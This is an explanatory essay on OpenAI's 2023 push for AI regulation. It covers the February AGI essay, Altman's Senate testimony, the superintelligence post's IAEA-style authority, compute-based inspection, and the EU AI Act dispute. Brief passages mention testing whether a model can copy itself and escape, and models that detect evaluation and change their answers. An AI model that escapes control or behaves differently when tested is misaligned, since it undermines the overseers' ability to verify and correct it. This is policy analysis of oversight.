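# OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" and its 2023 campaign for AI regulation

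## What OpenAI said about regulation before May 2023

"Governance of superintelligence" is a short post that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published on 22 May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority that would inspect the most powerful AI systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programs. Six days earlier, Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license such systems. He was also meeting heads of government abroad in those weeks, and on 25 May OpenAI offered grants for experiments in gathering public input on AI rules. These moves look like a campaign for regulation, but it is harder to establish how far OpenAI planned them as one. Part of the evidence is what the company wrote between February and April 2023.

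### The company and its vocabulary

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk was one of the founders and its biggest initial donor, according to Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*. Progress turned out to depend more than the founders had expected on larger models and more computing power to train them, and they concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. In 2019 they set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and in January 2023 announced a further investment of several billion.

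In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described OpenAI as a company that "studies, builds, and deploys" AI. By early 2023, the public knew it for deployment. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot with OpenAI's technology in February 2023, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time.

In February 2023, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Its May post defined superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Neither definition includes a test that a regulator could apply to a particular system, so a rule aimed at either would need a measurable substitute, such as a score on dangerous abilities or the amount of compute used in training. Under licensing, which Altman proposed in May, a developer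 needs a government's permission to build or release certain models, and the government can revoke that permission.

The nuclear agency in the comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its powers depend largely on states' consent. Under its statute, the IAEA applies safeguards (inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material is going into weapons) to a state's own activities at that state's request. Most states have in effect already made this request, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, as the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) explains. Where safeguards apply, inspectors have the right to access, at any time, the places, data and people they need to account for the material.

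If the inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes it to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, calls this process automatic in theory and the politics around it treacherous. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and suspend a member's privileges. A member can also leave by giving written notice. Sanctions are up to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

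Iran shows the limits of the IAEA's power. Inspectors have had no access to key Iranian sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed some of them, and the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are uncertain. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted by 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reported that the step was largely symbolic because China and Russia can block sanctions. An AI inspectorate modeled on the IAEA could detect and report violations, but it would depend on governments to act on its reports.

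### The February essay

On 24 February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, with Altman as the only named author. He thanked ten people for reading drafts, including Jack Clark of the rival developer Anthropic, two Microsoft executives, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the most pessimistic people in the field.

Altman wrote that the risks of AGI included misuse, drastic accidents and disruption of society, and that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". But he argued that the potential benefits were so great that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop AGI's development forever. The benefits are a reason to think a halt undesirable, but he gave no separate argument that it was impossible. His objection to stopping "forever" did not rule out a temporary halt, and later in the same text he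 wrote that developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures".

He argued for releasing increasingly powerful systems in stages because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Planning "in a vacuum" would not work, in his view, and developers should learn from weaker systems in real use before they face a situation with only one chance to get it right. A gradual transition would also give people and institutions time to see what the technology does, adapt the economy and "put regulation in place" while the stakes are fairly low. The essay does not use the word "regulation" anywhere else.

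Altman also wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow "takeoff", the step from the first AGI to far more powerful successors. The argument was that if AGI arrives early, growth has to wait for more hardware to be built, whereas if it arrives late, the world will have accumulated a large stock of chips (a "compute overhang") that a new method could exploit all at once. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay, *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, later asked why someone with this worry would be raising money to manufacture AI chips, as Altman went on to do.

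The specific requests take up a single paragraph near the middle of the essay.

| Request | Who would have to act | How firmly Altman put it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits before the release of new systems | OpenAI and "efforts like ours" | Important; more detail to follow "later this year" |
| Outside review before training starts | Developers of future systems | May be important "at some point" |
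| A limit on how fast the compute for new models grows | "The most advanced efforts", by agreement | May be important "at some point" |
| Public standards for stopping a training run, judging a model safe to release, or withdrawing it | Nobody in particular | Important |
| Insight into training runs "above a certain scale" | "Major world governments" | Important |

Altman gave no numbers or deadlines for these proposals. He did not say how large a training run would have to be before governments should know of it, who would choose the auditors, or what would happen if a developer failed an audit. The only timetable was for OpenAI's promise to say more about audits. He wrote that it was important for companies like OpenAI to submit to audits, but did not pledge that OpenAI would. The compute limit depended on rivals agreeing to it. The only role he gave governments was to be informed, a request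 The Decoder put in its headline, *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*.

Elsewhere in the text, Altman promised that OpenAI would grow more cautious as its systems approached AGI, change its release plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, and run experiments to gather outside opinion on the limits of AI use. OpenAI returned to this last idea in its May grants. Altman also pointed to commitments already in force: the cap on returns, the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests, and a clause in OpenAI's Charter about assisting other organizations instead of racing them in the last stage before AGI. In each case, OpenAI itself would decide whether the time to act had come.

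### An oil company's climate statement

Scott Alexander (2023) mainly criticized that open-ended timing in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his widely read blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change. The company would promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but would have no plan to pump less oil in the meantime.

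Alexander acknowledged that warming does harm gradually, whereas a chatbot may be harmless and only some later system dangerous, but argued that releasing harmless chatbots still reduced the time left for research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which left researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he suspected the forecasters had overreacted. He also argued that OpenAI was not following its own reasoning, because a company that wanted society to adapt gradually would wait for people and researchers to absorb each system before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, had helped with Bing's chatbot in February and was expected to announce GPT-4 within months.

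Alexander then tried to build a better case for OpenAI, stressing that he was guessing. A careful company with a two-year lead might do well to keep it and use it later, when there are dangerous systems to study. An early scare might also prompt governments to act while there was still time. He doubted both arguments. Leads had lasted only months, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic soon had comparable language models, and the alignment researchers he knew already had more than enough to study. Above all, the plan required companies to become model citizens when the stakes and possible profits were highest.

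Still, Alexander gave the essay credit. He wrote that OpenAI had "unilaterally offered to destroy the world a bit less", and he thought its critics should accept the offer and hold the company to it. He called the Charter clause "a great start" but asked for firmer triggers that specify who decides whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, and whether that rival is safety-conscious. He guessed that the audit passage referred to ARC Evals, a new project for testing the safety of models, and found that encouraging. In early 2023 he was already describing OpenAI's statements as a campaign, though regulation was not yet its theme. He called the essay "the latest volley in that campaign", meaning a series of signals from Altman that safety was a priority.

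Soares replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Soares (2023), *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, prints parts of Altman's draft beside Soares's comments and the final text, showing what the consultation changed. Soares had told Altman that the promise to change plans if the balance of harms shifted was too vague to understand. Altman specified in the final version that he meant plans "around continuous deployment", but still didn't say what would trigger a change. After Soares objected that capabilities work was running far ahead of safety work, Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise.

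Soares did not change his mind on the central question. He did not think that releasing weak systems would prepare anyone for the sudden change he expected, and he believed OpenAI was "on track to get everyone killed" whatever its essay said, writing that "the actions are what ultimately matter, not the words". He agreed that a permanent halt was undesirable, but he was more opposed to shared control than Altman, calling it reckless in the short term to spread access to AGI and its governance widely. His published comments do not address the audits or the compute limit. One reader on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI risk that carried a copy of the essay, was glad to have Altman's views in writing. The reader called the statements "cheap words" that were still better than silence, and thought that ChatGPT had sped up the race between developers and made the coordination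 Altman wanted harder.

### The pause letter and Altman's answer

A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter quoted in full Altman's sentence about outside review and slower growth in compute, which gave no date, and added, "We agree. That point is now." It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, a system of audits and certification, and liability for harm. The institute's website dates the letter 22 March, but Mathews reported its publication on 29 March, with more than 1,200 signatures by the next day.

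The letter was more definite about time than the essay was, but only slightly more definite about scale. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said that total training compute was a good proxy for a model's power and that a pause could apply above "some threshold". Outsiders could not work out that threshold from GPT-4, because OpenAI had withheld the model's training compute, citing competition and safety (Gizmodo, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*). The public debate about compute limits therefore lacked its most useful number, though OpenAI could still show the figure to governments, which is all the February essay had asked for.

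Altman responded to the letter on 13 April, speaking by video link at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with," Fox News quoted him as saying. He said that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety between finishing its training and releasing it, and he agreed that the safety bar had to rise with capabilities. But he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Newsio, 2023). He denied a claim in an earlier version that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and said it would not do so "for some time". He also said that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety problems the letter had left out.

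That last objection has some force, since a cap on the size of training runs doesn't restrict new uses of a finished model. In the press accounts, however, Altman did not respond to the institute's use of his own sentence or propose another point at which outside review or a compute limit should begin. OpenAI first paused development over safety concerns in August 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

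### The safety post of 5 April

OpenAI had published a broader statement, *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), before the MIT event. It appeared on 5 April, a week after the pause letter. SiliconANGLE's *Amid 'hallucinations,' OpenAI details how it's striving to improve the accuracy* (2023) reported that this was hours after President Biden had called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products. Most of the post concerns ordinary product safety, including age limits, personal data in training text and false answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content. The post does not mention AGI, audits or compute limits.

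OpenAI was more direct about regulation than Altman had been in February. Powerful systems should undergo rigorous safety evaluations, the company wrote, and "regulation is needed to ensure that such practices are adopted". It argued that safety work might sometimes need more than the six months OpenAI had spent on GPT-4, so policymakers and developers would have to ensure that AI was governed effectively worldwide, "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". This is a familiar argument for binding rules, since a company that waits loses ground to competitors that do not, unless they all have to wait.

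This argument is also an easy one for a market leader to make, since OpenAI said it already followed "such practices". The post did not include the details needed to judge how much the requested regulation would burden OpenAI or its rivals. OpenAI wrote only that it was talking to governments about "the best form such regulation could take".

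## The Senate testimony and the superintelligence post, 16 to 22 May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath before a US Senate subcommittee and answered some questions that OpenAI's April post had left open. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, appeared with him. Hendrix (2023) published the exchanges in full the same day in *Transcript*. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

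### What Altman asked of the Senate

Altman gave his most specific answer to Senator John Kennedy, who asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman's first was a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. His second was a set of safety standards that would require models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, including a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. His third was independent audits by experts from neither the company nor the agency. When Kennedy asked whether he would run the agency, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

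In his written testimony, Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold. With registration alone, a government would only know that a model exists. He went further at the hearing. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license and asked whether AI tools should need one too, and Altman replied that OpenAI had "been calling for this". In February he had asked only that governments know about large training runs.

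Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models would need a license. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of compute used on a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to draw up but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named models that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and models that could help create new biological agents. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a field, Altman said he meant it for the systems that would come on the way to AGI, not for what current models could do.

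These answers are hard to reconcile. Altman had already told Senator Josh Hawley that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Marcus cited an unpublished study in which opinionated language models had changed their users' views. A persuasion threshold, taken literally, might have applied to GPT-4.

Durbin raised the problem of AI from abroad, which a US agency could not reach. Marcus favored an international agency and Altman backed him, saying "We've done it before with the IAEA". Altman thought the United States could use its power over companies in the chip supply chain to set standards that other countries would have to adopt. He was less definite when Graham brought up China, saying the arrangement did not have to be a world organization as long as its controls had global effect.

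### The other two witnesses

Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, though she later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine a need for a monitoring body. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its use is hard to specify in advance. IBM's approach has the advantage of being practical. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers domestic rules on applications broadly feasible but finds traditional regulation much weaker against development at the global frontier, which is what Altman wanted to license.

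Marcus modeled his proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before a wide release, a developer would have to show outside scientists that the benefits exceeded the harms, and an agency could recall the product afterwards. Review would depend on the number of users. He spoke repeatedly of products that reach a hundred million people, so it would have applied to chatbots already on the market. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, found that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly in some respects, because the regulated product is hard to define and the risks are too uncertain to estimate by ordinary methods. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a new AI super-regulator could clash with existing agencies. It recommended incident reports and third-party audits, which would inform the government without requiring a drastic increase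 in its capacity.

### The post of 22 May

Six days later, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever opened by saying that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. They wrote that superintelligence would be more powerful than any earlier technology, and that because the risk might be existential, the world could not "just be reactive".

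The three founders offered initial thoughts on three needs, starting with coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbs many current efforts, or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, backed by a new organization. In February Altman had suggested limiting the growth of compute. Compute can be counted, but a yearly limit on capability requires an agreed way to measure it, which the founders did not supply.

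The second need was "something like an IAEA", an international authority over any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set levels of security. These powers would exceed those of the IAEA, which relies on governments to act on its reports. The founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make their idea workable. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then implement them. The founders did not explain how national rules would turn into an international authority, or why states would submit to it.

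Technical research on making a superintelligence safe was the third need, and they called it an open question.

Companies and open-source projects working below a "significant capability threshold" would be exempt from this regulation, "including burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The post mentions licenses nowhere else, less than a week after Altman had put them first on his list for Kennedy. The international authority would deal with existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. The founders wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the outer bounds for AI systems. They did not yet know how to do this but planned to experiment, and the grants followed three days later.

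They also said OpenAI was building the technology because they expected it to lead to a much better world and thought that trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that because the potential gains were enormous, the cost was falling every year and the number of developers was rising, a halt would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

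Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating* treated the post as the next step after the testimony. Both used the IAEA comparison, which supports that reading. But Altman had brought it up in reply to Durbin, after Marcus had proposed an international agency, and minutes later he told Graham that a world organization was optional. The shared comparison is therefore weak evidence that the testimony and the post were planned together.

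### The three texts compared

| | February essay | Testimony, 16 May | Post, 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | OpenAI and similar "efforts" | Developers of models above a capability threshold | Any effort above a capability or compute threshold |
| Who enforces | Nobody; governments are informed | A US agency that can revoke licenses, with global standards to follow | An international authority, after voluntary and national steps |
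| Audits | Independent, before release | Independent, against set safety standards | At the authority's demand |
| Compute tracking | Governments know of large training runs | None requested; compute is a possible way to set the threshold | Compute and energy use |
| Limits on growth | Agreed limit on compute, "at some point" | None | Possible yearly limit on capability |
| Public input | Experiments in gathering outside opinion | Society and governments set the systems' values | Worldwide democratic decision on bounds and defaults |

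Little of this applied to existing products such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months before the hearing. The February essay would have called for an independent audit before GPT-4's release. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it let outside experts test the model early, and Altman told the Senate about a "preliminary" evaluation by the Alignment Research Center of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. The superintelligence post would have added no requirements for GPT-4, and by the account Altman gave Hirono, the model would not have needed a license. His written testimony did, however, ask for outside testing and published results for the most powerful models.

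A compute threshold could also have exempted GPT-4. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ that became a common threshold for extra scrutiny.

The February essay, the testimony and the post would lead to very different treatment of a system that outperforms experts in most fields. Under the essay, its developer should submit to an audit, and perhaps to outside review before training, but could refuse both. Under the testimony, the developer would need a license to build and release the system, and could not release it if it failed a test such as the one for self-replication. Under the post, international inspectors could restrict its deployment and set its security requirements. The developer might also have to delay the system to stay within a yearly limit on capability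 growth, or might have become part of a government project before building it.

A license to build such a system cannot depend on tests of the system, because it does not exist yet. Belfield observes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, and that governments therefore use compute as a proxy. Regulators could use Altman's preferred capability tests to control release, but to control training they would have to use compute, which he considered a less accurate measure.

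### Regulatory capture and present harms

The suspicion that OpenAI was asking for rules that suited OpenAI came up at the hearing. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and he preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that only the big companies could follow them, while nothing really changed. Altman had just told Senator Peter Welch that regulation should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that small companies and open-source developers needed room. The exemption in the post follows the same principle.

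*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) argued that if only a handful of developers were licensed, thousands of applications would depend on the same few models and share their security flaws. The licensed companies would also gain influence in policy debates and could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the lobbying for licenses could itself be seen as regulatory capture. They also held that licensing was unenforceable, which is hard to reconcile with their concern about market concentration, since a rule that nobody can enforce should not protect anyone's market. Both claims can hold only if licensing binds law-abiding firms and misses the rest, which is a real possibility and would be the worst result.

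The exemption protects a startup with a small model, but not a challenger whose model reaches the threshold. In 2023, however, the cost of training already kept most challengers out. Altman told Booker that only a few companies would have the resources to train true frontier models. If training becomes much cheaper, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, a license tied to a fixed capability would become the main obstacle for challengers.

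An agency can also come to depend on the industry's knowledge. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" a regulator without scientific expertise. Altman had by then offered Kennedy a list of tests for the agency to use and names of people who might run it. The exemption does not affect this danger, and I would not expect a rule about thresholds to do so. The remedy is to fund independent experts.

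Montgomery's worry, she told Welch, was that a debate about a new agency might leave companies unaccountable for harms they were already causing, such as election misinformation. OpenAI's founders gave existing systems a few lines in the post, judging the risks "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and society's likely approaches appropriate. Senators of both parties had spent much of the hearing calling Congress's approach to one Internet technology, social media, a failure.

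At the hearing Altman had supported several rules for current products, including labels on generated images and a right to keep one's data out of training. A narrow international authority would not stop countries from passing such rules. The objection is stronger against the licensing proposal if a legislature enacts only licensing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* called licensing alone insufficient, especially if it covers only efforts above a certain scale of capabilities.

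### Can inspectors check AI as they check uranium?

Researchers have argued over the IAEA comparison ever since. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" commonly argue that software spreads and changes in ways that nuclear material does not, that private companies lead the field, that institutions move too slowly, and that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger.

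*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the technical difficulty of inspecting AI models. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and they do not need to be as capable as what they inspect. Tests of an AI model can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that the model lacks one. Some models also detect that they are being tested and change their answers.

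Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires physical infrastructure. By 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But Hatz reports from the literature on compute controls that chips give off no radiation, and once someone releases a trained model, controlling the hardware may come too late.

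This reply holds for half of the authority's work, since inspectors could find and visit large sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The authority would also have to judge whether the model inside is safe, and counting chips does not settle that.

Other countries would also have to consent. Altman saw American leverage over chips as a way to bring them in, and Belfield would offer access to advanced chips as a reward for accepting inspection. The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. The United States proposed it in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to one of the studies in Hatz's review. China could object to an authority that rests on American chip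 controls for the same reason. Belfield's answer is to start small, as the IAEA did when its safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and to let countries build agreement about the risks through shared testing.

### How much surveillance would the authority need?

The founders had rejected a halt partly because it would require global surveillance, but the authority they proposed would also need a good deal of it. To inspect "any effort" above the threshold, it would have to find developers who do not come forward, and enforcing a ban on the same systems would require finding them too. The IAEA's experience suggests that meters and cameras would not be enough. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of Iraq's covert program and of Iran's nuclear work depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

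*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how much such a search could find. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined inspectorate would find more. If the authority also tracked every new chip from the factory, it would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

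A ban would be more intrusive than licensing in one respect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms if states controlled only compute, so a draft treaty against premature superintelligence also restricts research. Licensing also gives developers a reason to declare themselves, since they may continue their work. But a shutdown is simpler to verify at a site that inspectors already know, because inspectors who let a site run must work out what its chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as the reliable last resort.

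Better algorithms would also make the authority's job harder. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and that Falcon, a leading open-source language model in mid-2023, was trained on 384 chips in two months. A cluster of that size is far too small for satellites to pick out. As smaller clusters became able to produce dangerous abilities, the authority would have to lower its compute threshold and search more buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden sites is the first part of such a regime to fail. Surveillance could therefore begin with a few enormous data centers and grow toward the kind the founders had cited as a reason against a ban. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that licensing would gain a few years at most. Those years could be valuable if researchers used them to learn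 how to make a superintelligence safe, but the founders did not estimate how long that would take.

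## The world tour, the European AI Act and the grants for public input

An international authority would need governments' agreement, and Altman was already visiting them when the superintelligence post appeared on 22 May. He had arranged the trip before he made his proposals that month. WeeTracker's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AI Revolution On Nigeria Tour* says he announced it in a tweet on 29 March 2023, seven weeks before the Senate hearing.

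### A visit to users, with governments added

The tweet invited users, developers and anyone interested in AI to meet Altman and bring feedback and feature requests. *ChatGPT maker, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to visit India* (D'Cruze, 2023) reported the next day that Altman planned to visit 16 cities on five continents, and hoped to give talks in some of them and meet policymakers.

Altman met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on 10 April. According to ETCentric's *OpenAI's Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023), he promised to work with Japan on privacy and data protection. He also said OpenAI was "looking at opening an office" there. Japan's chief cabinet secretary said the government would consider using ChatGPT if privacy and security concerns could be settled. VentureBeat, which by then counted 17 cities on the tour, noted that OpenAI was under pressure from the pause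 letter and Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and suggested that "some political glad-handing" might be in order.

Altman's main trip began in May with Toronto, Washington, Rio de Janeiro and Lagos. Semafor called it a "listening tour" for ChatGPT's users and reported that OpenAI had not invited the press to Lagos, where Altman met entrepreneurs, students and government representatives. In Europe he met President Emmanuel Macron of France, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of Britain, Chancellor Olaf Scholz of Germany, and leading politicians in Spain and Poland. Quartz reported that he also met Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In June he visited Israel, Jordan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea, and met Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Yoon Suk Yeol. OpenAI reported in *Insights from global conversations* (2023) that the trip covered 25 cities in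 22 countries over four weeks and included meetings with "dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state".

Much of the tour was ordinary promotion. Fortune (2023) described a London audience that wanted selfies and startup advice, and a tour meant for entrepreneurs, developers and students. OpenAI's account starts with customers, such as a French grocery chain that used its tools to reduce food waste. Quartz wrote that Altman was trying "to shape regulation before it shapes him". The March announcement suggests that he planned the tour to meet users and added politicians where he could. By late May, however, the hearing and the post had given him something specific to discuss with heads of government, and he held dozens of meetings with senior officials, more than a product tour needs.

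Altman came closest to describing a plan in London on 24 May, when he told Perrigo, a correspondent for TIME, that OpenAI would begin speaking publicly about the redistribution of wealth in 2024. He called this "kind of a next-year project for us". Perrigo wrote in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023) that it would be much like what OpenAI was already doing on AI regulation. If that comparison was Altman's own, OpenAI treated regulation as its public theme for 2023, but this would not show that it had planned the hearing, the post and the tour as a sequence.

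### What Altman asked for and what governments answered

Altman repeated the post's central proposal in Abu Dhabi on 6 June. He spoke of existential risk and cited the IAEA as a case where the world had agreed to put guardrails on a very dangerous technology. He called his message nuanced, because AI is "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast", according to Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023). On 30 May he had joined hundreds of industry leaders in signing a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no agency or rule, so signing it did not mean supporting an inspectorate.

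His other requests varied with the host. In New Delhi he said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea" and recommended research to improve public services such as health care, according to Phartiyal (2023). He said that he and Modi had spent an hour discussing India's opportunities and the need to think about global regulation.

India's minister of state for information technology, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, called Altman a smart man but said India had "our own views on how AI should have guardrails". He said "more power to it" if a "United Nations of AI" was eventually created, but India would not wait for one before protecting its own citizens online (both remarks are quoted in The Quint's *From Modi's Office to IIIT Delhi*). His position is compatible with OpenAI's post, which left most rules to individual countries, but he did not say whether India would admit inspectors.

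The speakers before Altman in Abu Dhabi included Andrew Jackson, who ran an AI company owned by G42, a group with ties to the UAE's national security adviser. Jackson said the country would be "central to AI regulation globally". Euronews reported his remark alongside warnings from rights groups that the UAE and other Gulf states regularly use spyware on activists and journalists. "Governance of superintelligence" did not specify which governments would run an authority with powers to inspect AI systems and monitor computing, or how they might use the information.

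UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the most favorable answer on 12 June. He said he "would be favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, VOA reported, but added that he had no authority to create one because "only member states can create it", as the Port Stephens Examiner quoted him. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* slightly overstated his support. Guterres could appoint advisers himself, and he planned to have a high-level body at work by the end of the year to review how AI is governed and make recommendations.

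OpenAI reported on 29 June that the policymakers it had met were "supportive of exploring a global framework to manage powerful future AI systems". It did not name any government, and a government could support exploring a framework without committing to join one. OpenAI said the policymakers also wanted continuing dialogue with the leading laboratories and safety commitments from them. Its next steps were to improve performance in languages other than English, keep prices accessible, test for safety before release and develop ways to trace AI-generated content. The list, published five weeks after the superintelligence post, did not include licenses or an international inspectorate.

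### "Cease operating"

A binding law in the European Union was much closer than an international agency. The EU's AI Act, then in draft, sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring. "High-risk" systems, such as recruitment tools and medical devices, would have to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment to show that they did. A model such as GPT-4 fits this scheme badly because it has no single use. Customers might use it to write poems or screen job applicants.

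On 24 May, two days after the superintelligence post, Altman told reporters at University College London that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft AI Act. Perrigo reported that his main concern was that the law might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4 themselves as high-risk. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply, but if it could not, "we'll cease operating". He warned that some requirements might be technically impossible to meet. He also called the law "not inherently flawed" and said he wanted something between the European and American approaches.

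Taken literally, this was nearly a truism, since a company that cannot obey a law has to leave the market. But Altman also said that the draft "would be over-regulating" and that he had heard "it's going to get pulled back". Lawmakers took the two remarks together as pressure. The Star's *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023) quoted Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, as saying that Parliament should not let American companies blackmail it. She added that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency and safety, its systems were not fit for Europe. Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the drafting in Parliament, did not expect the draft to be diluted "anytime soon" and invited Altman to come and explain his concerns. Altman had canceled a planned visit to Brussels, according to two people who knew of it.

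Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, wrote that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also promoted a voluntary pact for companies until the law was ready (Malay Mail, 2023). The superintelligence post had suggested much the same first step, with companies adopting future rules before they were required to.

On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was "excited to continue to operate here and of course have no plans to leave" (DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023)). A technology lawyer quoted by The Star had already said OpenAI was unlikely to give up a market of nearly 500 million people.

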